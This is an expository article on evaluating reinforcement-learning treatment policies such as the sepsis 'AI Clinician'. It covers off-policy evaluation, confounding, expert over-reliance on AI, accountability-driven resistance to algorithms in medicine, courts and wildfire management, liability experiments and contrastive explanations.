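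Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients who each need five decisions, and doctors take the policy's recommended action with probability 0.3 each time. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100. About 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the records, or 2 patients, follow the policy throughout, and each of those patients gets a weight of 1/0.3⁵, or about 412. If both survive, the policy's estimated value is 2 × 412 × 100 / 1,000 = 82. If one of them dies, the estimate is 0. If three patients happen to match and all survive, it is 123, although no policy can score above 100.

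Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski's group used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In this example, the result is the average reward of the matching patients. It can't exceed 100, but the policy gets a perfect score if the only matching patients are two survivors.

The problem is worse in real records than in the example because real records are longer. Gottesman and colleagues built a sepsis policy with as many states and actions as the AI Clinician and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a shorter record contains fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy can disagree. Even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common action matched the treatment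 of only 167 patients.

Researchers can avoid this shortage by calculating a policy's value from the model's own transition probabilities, but they are then evaluating the policy with the same model that produced it. In the same experiment, this method gave the learned policy a value of about 70. Because later rewards counted for less, a policy that prevented every death would have scored only about 50 with stays of ordinary length. To reach 70, it would also have had to cut the average stay by more than half.

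Some researchers use a simpler check and see whether patients died less often when their doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern, but they got similar results for a policy that recommended doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were far smaller than the largest ones in the records. Distance from the recommendation therefore mostly measured how ill the patient was. A claim that patients do better when their doctors agree with a policy needs much more support than this check provides.

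### How records produce bad policies

Confounding occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. In an invented example, a model assigns 1,000 patients to the same state, but half are severely ill and half are not. Doctors can tell which are which by looking at them. A drug lowers the death rate from 10% to 8% in the less ill patients and from 50% to 40% in the severely ill, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

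| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the treated patients died almost twice as often as the untreated because the doctors treated the sickest patients first. A model that cannot distinguish the groups will learn never to give the drug. Off-policy evaluation will not reveal the error, because it uses the same states. It will estimate that 18% of patients would die under the new policy, compared with the 26% who died under the doctors, but 30% would die if the hospital adopted the policy. Adding more patient records would not correct the error, even if they came from a second hospital, if its doctors also treat the sickest patients first.

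The doctors used information that the model did not have, which distorted what it learned from their decisions. A doctor who objects that "this patient looks too ill to leave untreated" has noticed the missing information.

Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of error in practice. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data therefore linked aggressive treatment with death and included very few minimally treated patients for comparison.

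Coarse states can also make a policy's recommendations unstable. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted the same patients into 100 groups, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies gave the same recommendation as the first one only 26% of the time. A doctor who rejected one of these recommendations might well have received a different one from another starting point.

Limiting the actions a model can choose from can have a similar effect. A model that could only decide whether to put patients on a breathing tube recommended the tube far more often than doctors did, because it had no other treatment to recommend for patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

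The reward may also leave out something that experts care about. For example, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a policy rewarded for short hospital stays may send patients home too early. Zhao also argues that developers should forbid unacceptable treatments outright, because gains elsewhere can outweigh even a large penalty.

### The asthma rule

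The standard example of people catching a learned error comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

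Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably been admitting asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that had kept them alive.

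The doctors could accept the data and still object, as they did, to using a prediction about patients who receive the usual care to decide who should receive that care. Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it but rejected the network because they could not see what else it had learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnant women were safe to send home, because they too had received especially attentive care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient characteristics in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

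Caruana and colleagues later analyzed records of 14,199 of the pneumonia patients using a more accurate model that people could still read and edit. It too rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that early or aggressive care also explained these patterns.

The objection in this case depended on being able to read the rule. A doctor who saw only a low risk score for one asthmatic patient might have attributed it to the patient's age or blood pressure. The case also favours experts, because even people without medical training would question the rule. Objections to sepsis recommendations rarely have such firm support.

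### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A few months after the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors had scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 runs. They asked how leaving patients with sepsis untreated could be better on average.

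Komorowski and colleagues replied that evaluating a no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that this effect could not explain the AI Clinician's high score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply rules out the simplest form of the bias. But they also conceded that the evaluation method can rank a terrible policy above doctors, and they did not establish that the patients used to calculate the AI Clinician's score were typical.

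Jeter and colleagues also argued that the AI Clinician was not graded on hard cases. When a patient dies despite the best care, the death counts against the doctors, but it drops out of the policy's score if the policy would have chosen a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that any disagreement gives the method little information, whoever was right, so the method does not favour the policy. Their answer holds if the 750 states capture how ill each patient was. Otherwise, a policy can improve its score by avoiding the treatments doctors give dying patients.

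To see what such a policy would recommend, Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It had a high estimated value, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during many hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They added that the patient's doctors had also tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours, presumably for reasons not recorded in the data. The example does not show that the AI Clinician is wrong, but it does illustrate that a policy with a high estimated value can make a very strange recommendation.

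The two groups disagreed less about the use of four-hour time blocks. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor is given. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug, and Jeter and colleagues warned that a model could learn to copy this. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

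They had a better answer to the complaint that their reward ignored blood pressure. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets in sepsis, so a policy that ignores the usual target doesn't necessarily give worse care. An expert may object to a policy because it ignores a goal that matters less than the expert believes.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patient courses. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually choose, so the match is little evidence of what would happen under the new policy, which is the point in dispute.

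A doctor at the bedside could notice two further problems. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. It also ignores a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

The AI Clinician's critics and developers agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Three of the developers co-authored the 2018 experiment in which only 25 patients counted. They also helped to write Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which tells readers to ask whether the model had all the information that doctors used, how many patients the estimate is really based on, and whether the policy will behave as intended. Nobody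 knew, therefore, whether the policy was better than the doctors who were asked to follow it, though none of this proves that it would harm patients. A trade report, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, nevertheless said that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

### A later policy for starting vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, avoided several of these problems by asking a narrower question. For patients already receiving noradrenaline, the policy decided each hour only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with short-term measures such as blood pressure and organ function. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

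The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeds a certain level, did worse than the doctors.

The 19% figure is more credible than a raw comparison of death rates, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. Neither the step length nor the weighting has an obviously correct value. The records also lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors had brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both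 following the policy and survival by a ratio of about 1.46 each, which is not very strong. One possibility they suggest is that doctors who start vasopressin early may simply be watching their patients more closely.

Outside evidence on vasopressin is mixed. The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths. ICU Management & Practice (2025) reports an observational study in which patients who received the drug within six hours had much lower odds of dying. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another observational study and concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than arbitrary time limits. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie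 Achamallah says that the OVISS study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomised trial of the policy could settle much of this, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for one before doctors use it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Zhao's September 2026 review describes prospective evaluations of learned healthcare policies as scarce and the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

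### When experts fail to object

Experts do not reliably notice a bad policy. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians the chance to discover that an AI was wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the drug had the same effect on both groups. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

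In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of the others, so many patients missed a drug that would have helped them. The physicians later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the "high" group and 51 for the others, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

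In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct answer was 0. On average, they had left about 25 patients untreated and seen around 18 of them recover.

The physicians had difficulty partly because following the labels left them with little evidence that could show the labels were wrong. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three untreated ones for comparison. Doctors who closely follow a real policy will have the same trouble finding out whether the alternative was better.

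Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Unlike an intensive-care doctor who sees an odd recommendation for a familiar illness, they had no prior belief that the labels could contradict. The experiments are better evidence that physicians learn poorly from outcomes than that they give up firm beliefs.

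Expertise gives doctors only limited protection against wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Many radiologists accepted wrong suggestions after a short run of correct ones, so a hospital may miss errors like these if it treats its doctors' lack of objections as proof that a policy is safe.

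### What a surprising recommendation is evidence of

A surprising recommendation is evidence against both the policy and the expert's own belief. How much the expert should lower their confidence in each depends on how well supported it was beforehand, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

A doctor is 90% sure that a certain kind of patient needs fluid and 80% sure that the policy is sound. The policy then recommends no fluid for such a patient. A sound policy has a 1% chance of recommending this if the patient needs fluid and a 50% chance if not. A flawed policy has a 20% chance in either case. The last column is the initial probability of each combination multiplied by the chance of the recommendation.

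| Policy | Doctor's belief | Initial probability | Chance of this recommendation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | True | 72% | 1% | 0.72% |
| Sound | False | 8% | 50% | 4.00% |
| Flawed | True | 18% | 20% | 3.60% |
| Flawed | False | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |

The products add up to 8.72%. The two rows with a sound policy make up 4.72 percentage points of this, so the doctor's trust in the policy should fall from 80% to 54%. The two rows in which the belief is true make up 4.32 points, so confidence in the belief should also fall, from 90% to 50%.

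If the doctor had been 99% sure of the belief, trust in the policy would have fallen to 23% and confidence in the belief only to 92%. The doctors who heard the asthma rule were in roughly this position, since they knew about the dangers of asthma from sources other than the project's records. If the doctor had instead been 98% sure of the policy, perhaps because it had done well in randomised trials, trust in it would have fallen only to 94% and confidence in the belief to 20%.

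The doctor therefore needs realistic starting estimates of how likely the doctor's own belief and the policy are to be right. Feeling certain of a belief is a poor guide to whether it is right, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. Specialists dispute the belief that fluids should come before vasopressors, so it deserves less confidence than the belief that asthma is dangerous. A high score in off-policy evaluation should not raise trust in the policy much, because a badly confounded policy can also score well.

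The doctor also has more reason to doubt the policy if a known flaw would produce the same recommendation. Advice to give less treatment to the sickest patients is typical of confounding. If a flawed policy had a 60% chance of making the recommendation in the example, instead of 20%, the doctor's trust in the policy would fall to 28% while the belief would stay at 69%. Ten such recommendations for similar patients would add little to the first, because one flaw could produce them all.

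Surprising recommendations also tend to have the least data behind them, because doctors are surprised by treatments they seldom give, and those treatments are rare in the records. Doctors had chosen some of the AI Clinician's recommended actions 5% of the time or less. If a patient needed three such actions in a row, at most one record in 8,000 would show what happens. According to the 2019 guidelines, learning from records is therefore likely to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

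One patient's outcome seldom shows whether the doctor or the policy was right, because, as Sivaraman and colleagues point out, the effect of a sepsis treatment on an individual is largely unknowable. A doctor who doubts both the policy and their own belief can learn more by asking how many similar patients received the recommended treatment, how ill they were, and why their doctors chose it.

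## The view that experts resist because they answer for the outcome

Sociologists who study algorithms at work point out that experts have concerns beyond which decision is best. If a patient dies, relatives, colleagues and perhaps a court will ask the doctor, not the model, for an explanation. On this account, refusal depends on whom people blame when a decision goes wrong, whose status the model threatens and what the organisation rewards, so an expert may refuse even a recommendation they believe is correct.

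### Resistance in courts, newsrooms and a sales department

In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin compared web journalism with criminal justice. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then gathered information on four criminal courts, three American and one French. The newsrooms had software that counted each article's readers. Many courts had scores that estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date.

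*Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford University, 2017) reports that managers praised these tools but many of the intended users did not. Some journalists avoided the traffic figures on principle. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors", and called the data behind the scores controversial. People who never open a tool cannot be objecting to its recommendation in a particular case, so their resistance must have another cause.

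Brayne and Christin, who studied police as well as courts, trace the resentment to fears that algorithms would devalue professional skills and let managers watch staff more closely. People responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Judges may also worry about their standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who uses it. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing.

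Experts can also resist an algorithm while appearing to accept it. Stella Pachidi and colleagues spent two years studying the sales department of a large telecoms company, where 100 account managers sold to other businesses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) describes how these managers had built relationships with customers over lunches and sporting events and kept track of the customers' family lives. Data scientists who knew little about sales then introduced an algorithm that used past records to identify sales opportunities.

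The account managers pretended to use the tool and carried on as before. The data scientists hid this from management and said the tool was a great success. Management then adopted it fully, and the account managers lost their jobs. *Make way for the algorithms*, the paper from the study, describes this as a change in the company's "regime of knowing", meaning its shared view of what is worth knowing and who has the authority to decide. The account managers' standing had come from their personal knowledge of customers, which lost its value when the company came to rely on predictions from data.

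Management had no real evidence that the algorithm worked better than the old methods, so the study does not show that the account managers were wrong to resist. It does show that an organisation can misread its staff. If it only asks them whether they use a model, it may record that they accept the model when they do not.

### Radiologists and results they could not justify

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital. Over ten months they watched the radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses, some with AI tools and some without. Radiologists who used a tool formed their own opinion before looking at its result. The tools had performed well in published tests but gave no reasons for their results. They disagreed with the radiologists in most of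 the cases the researchers observed.

The lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans before accepting or overruling the result, because they did not want to accept its findings unchecked. One asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "at the end of the day, you're still responsible".

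The breast specialists mostly dismissed their tool's results after a quick look. On a typical day, they each saw over 100 patients and spent less than three minutes per patient. The tool marked many areas that they had already judged harmless. It also sometimes left a worrying area unmarked, but one radiologist explained that "you couldn't use that information" to decide against a biopsy. This makes sense for someone who has to answer for a missed cancer. An unnecessary biopsy also harms the patient, but a radiologist who orders one can at least point to the suspicious area to justify it.

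In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones by comparing an x-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". One radiologist said that if anyone asked how they knew that, they would have to reply, "I don't really know". The radiologists rarely changed their estimates.

All of these radiologists were responsible for their diagnoses, and attitudes to AI were similar across the departments. Responsibility alone therefore cannot explain why only the lung specialists used the results. It seems to have made radiologists unwilling to rely on results they could not check. The lung specialists could check much more easily than the others because they had detailed scans that they could examine from several angles. The breast specialists had little time, and the bone specialists could only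 look at the same x-ray again.

Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make experts more able to engage with a tool, but not necessarily more willing, because willingness also depends on professional norms and incentives. A feature showing which parts of an x-ray had mattered most for the bone-age result was technically possible, but the hospital had not installed it, so the study could not test whether it would have helped. We also do not know whether patients were worse off when radiologists ignored the tools, because the hospital lacked full information on patients' later outcomes.

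### Letting a forest fire burn

A good decision is especially hard to defend when its benefits take decades to arrive. When lightning starts a fire in an American national forest, a manager has to decide whether to put it out or let it burn. Putting it out spares the neighbours smoke and can protect homes and timber. But small fires clear away undergrowth, and if managers keep putting them out, the forest fills with fuel.

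*Reform forest fire management* (2015) reports that 98% of American wildfires are out before they reach 120 hectares. The remaining 2% often burn in extreme weather in forests full of fuel, and they account for 97% of firefighting costs and 97% of the area burned.

McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, computed policies for this decision in part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon, looking 100 years ahead. Disputes over forest policy in the region sometimes turned violent in the 1990s. The researchers hoped that timber companies, homeowners and other groups could negotiate more easily if they could change the goals and quickly see the resulting policy.

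Speed was the main technical problem, because simulating a century of lightning, weather, fire and regrowth could take seven hours. The researchers therefore ran the full simulator in advance and joined pieces of those runs together to estimate what a new policy would do. Each policy asked four questions about a fire:

- Will rain or snow probably put it out within eight days?
- How much fuel has built up in the forest?
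- How dry are the conditions?
- How close is the date to the start or end of the fire season?

The eight-day limit was fixed, but the other questions had 14 adjustable cut-off values in total. A search program called SMAC tried different combinations, used the results to choose the next ones, and kept the combination with the highest total reward. The researchers ran it with four sets of goals.

| Group | What counted towards the reward | Best policy found |
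|---|---|---|
| Timber companies | Timber revenue, firefighting costs | Let most fires burn |
| Home owners | Smoke, recreation | Put out about 80% of fires |
| Politicians who do not pay for firefighting | Timber revenue, ecology, smoke, recreation | Let most fires burn |
| All interests combined | All five of these | Let almost all fires burn |

In the simulations, timber harvests were often high after a fire, although one might expect timber companies to want every fire put out. When McGregor and colleagues checked the policies on the full simulator, only the home owners' policy was clearly better than the alternatives, including putting out every fire or none, so the other results are less certain.

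An invented example shows why a manager might not follow a policy of letting fires burn, even if that policy is best. Suppose a fire left to burn has a 2% chance of escaping and causing $100 million of damage, an average loss of $2 million. Putting it out costs $1 million but leaves more fuel for later fires.

| | Put the fire out | Let it burn |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from this fire | $1 million | $2 million |
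| Average loss from later fires | $9 million | $5 million |
| Total | $10 million | $7 million |

Letting the fire burn saves $3 million on average, but if it escapes, everyone will know who decided not to fight it. The savings come from avoiding damage over the following decades, so nobody can point to them, and the manager may have retired by then. If the manager puts the fire out and the extra fuel feeds a much larger fire 30 years later, nobody is likely to blame them. A manager whose employer looks only at the present fire therefore does better by putting it out.

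Evidence from wildfire management suggests that such incentives affect real decisions. Since 2009, US federal policy has given managers wide latitude to let natural fires burn where local plans allow it, but some studies suggest that managers remain reluctant to do so. For *Factors influencing wildfire management decisions after the 2009 US federal policy update* (2024), Fillmore, McCaffrey and colleagues interviewed 33 people about 15 fires in the 2021 season while the fires were still burning, so that hindsight would not colour the answers. They found 150 factors that influenced decisions, including institutional and political pressures as well as weather and fuel.

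Fillmore and colleagues also review a survey experiment which found that social and institutional pressures could lead managers to spend more on fighting fires. Econometric studies they review have repeatedly found that managers have incentives to choose cautious strategies, even though these tend to be poor value for money. But in another survey, managers' choices did not minimise expected losses, and they may have assigned too many resources to low-risk fires. Nobody could blame them for an answer in a survey, so habit or misjudgement probably explains part of their caution.

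A change in the rules does seem to have affected what managers choose. Until new guidance in 2009, managers who had begun to suppress a fire could not switch to managing it for the good of the forest. Young, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of policy change on wildland fire management strategies*, compared large fires in the western United States before and after the change. They estimate that the guidance and other advances at the time led managers to use something other than full suppression on 27% to 73% more fires.

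One of those other advances was a new decision-support system, so the guidance may not have been the only cause. But the research that Fillmore and colleagues review found that managers mostly used the system to document their decisions rather than to make them.

The evidence in these studies concerns fire managers' reluctance to let fires burn. Managers would have to overcome that reluctance to follow a learned policy that recommended letting a fire burn. None of the studies records managers accepting or refusing a learned policy, and McGregor and colleagues tested their policies only in simulations.

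### Blame for disagreeing with the model

Unlike a fire manager, who risks blame for departing from the usual practice, a radiologist may risk blame for departing from the AI, which would encourage compliance instead of refusal. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

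The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and 72.9% when the AI had found it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the chest case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

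Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. For example, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with a third of those who knew how often the AI wrongly called a scan clear.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by the same team, which tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both cases, so a second look may offer some legal protection even when it doesn't help the patient.

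Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out mathematically how this kind of blame changes decisions. In their main example, a judge detains a defendant if the risk of a new crime or a missed court date is above a threshold:

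threshold without a recommendation = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

threshold after a recommendation to detain = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Here c₁ is the loss from detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and c₂ is the loss from releasing someone who goes on to cause trouble. Δ is the judge's additional personal loss if they released that person against the model's advice. If c₁ is 1, c₂ is 4 and Δ is 0, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. Raising Δ to 5 lowers the threshold to 10%.

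Suppose a judge, after considering the model's recommendation and everything said in court, puts a defendant's risk at 15%. The judge would release the defendant if only the actual harms of release and detention mattered, but detains them for fear of the consequences of overruling the model. What the judge learned in court then does not affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a model should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which would leave the judge free to use such information.

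The same calculation leads experts to reject a model's recommendation if the extra penalty comes from departing from custom. A fire manager who faces a penalty Δ only when a fire they let burn escapes will put out some fires they would rather leave alone, even if a model recommends leaving them.

When a model makes a surprising medical recommendation, the pressure on the doctor to follow it conflicts with the pressure to provide usual care. Legal scholars had suggested that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults would judge such cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants. They included physicians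 because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system and then gave her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

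| The doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American participants rated doctors 0.42 points higher, for either dose, when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. They also rated doctors 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the doctors had followed the AI. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, a doctor could have only one of these advantages, so the ratings for accepting the advice (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) were about the same. The two ratings were also statistically equivalent in both German groups, although the test could have missed differences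 of less than half a standard deviation.

These results suggest that the risk of losing a lawsuit gives doctors little reason to reject unusual advice from an AI that their hospital already uses. That risk is highest for doctors who reject advice that agrees with standard care. But the experiment covered only one scenario, and a doctor who has never heard of these findings may still feel safer with the usual treatment.

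### Which refusals the account explains

The account is most useful for explaining why some experts refuse a recommendation they believe is right. A fire manager who understands the policy and has no private information about the fire may accept every figure in the table of losses and still put the fire out. The account also explains why some people resist a tool without looking at its recommendations, and why others, fearing for their jobs, pretend to follow it.

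Accountability explains much less about the sepsis experiments. The 24 clinicians in the first experiment worked through old records on a video call, so no patient could come to harm and nobody could sue them. Many still rejected the model's advice and gave medical reasons. Their doubts about the treatment are a simpler explanation than cautious habits brought from the ward, though such habits may have played a part.

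Fear of blame can lead experts either to refuse a recommendation or to follow it, so it can seem to explain any decision after the fact. To test this explanation, researchers would have to establish beforehand which choice would attract blame. They could then give all the experts the same recommendations, randomly assigning some to sign for the decision and others to have their employer take formal responsibility. If experts refused just as often when the employer was responsible, blame could not be the main reason. The workplace studies made no such comparison.

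Explaining the model's reasoning could prevent some of these refusals. The radiologist who could not say why a child's bones were "11 years 8 months" old needed a reason to give colleagues, and an explanation that the radiologist could check might have provided one. The fire manager already accepts the model's reasoning, so explaining it again would not help unless it also persuaded the people who would assign blame. Proof that the algorithm worked would have given the account managers at the telecoms company another reason to resist it.

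## Explanations that address the expert's own hypothesis

An expert who overrides a policy usually has another action in mind and a reason to think it better. If that reason is false, an explanation could change the expert's mind by addressing it. Most explanations of learned policies are unilateral, meaning they justify the model's choice without mentioning any alternative. Other methods start from the expert's alternative. Which of these methods can help depends on what the expert is wrong about, and all of them can mislead if the model is wrong.

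### Facts and foils

One of the sepsis clinicians could not see why low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The philosopher Peter Lipton analysed questions of this form, "why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. He called P the fact and Q the foil. When a recommendation surprises an expert, the fact is the action the model chose and the foil is the action the expert expected.

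Miller (2017) reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. People tend to ask why something happened when it surprises them, so they usually have an alternative, or foil, in mind even if they don't mention it. Miller quotes a question from research on automated planning that includes the foil: "Why didn't you do something else (that I would have done)?" According to research cited in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022), "why" and "why not" are the questions people most often ask intelligent systems.

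Whether an answer works depends on the foil, which is the alternative the questioner expected. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed. It fails if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

If a doctor asks why the policy recommends a vasopressor rather than fluid, "the patient's blood pressure is low" doesn't answer the question, because low pressure is a reason to give either. A useful answer has to cite something that favours the vasopressor, such as fluid already collecting in the patient's lungs.

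A contrast can also make the explainer's job easier. In another of Miller's examples, a program labels pictures of spiders, beetles and other small animals. A full explanation of why it called one animal a spider would cover the legs, eyes, wings and sting. To explain why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", the program only has to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

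However, the explainer first has to know the foil, the alternative the expert has in mind. A doctor who asks "Why a vasopressor?" may mean "rather than fluid", "rather than waiting an hour" or "rather than half that dose", and each question needs a different answer. One solution is to ask for the doctor's own plan before showing the recommendation. The doctors in the simulated hospital room prescribed first, so a contrastive tool could have used their prescriptions as foils.

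Miller cites two philosophers who deny that every "why" question has a foil, arguing that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole causal story. This may matter for experts who are still getting to know a policy. In a user study reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones.

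### Why a chart of important measurements leaves the foil untouched

A feature-importance chart ranks a model's inputs by how much each contributed to the output. The chart in the first sepsis experiment explained only the patient's state, so it would have looked the same if the model had recommended a different treatment.

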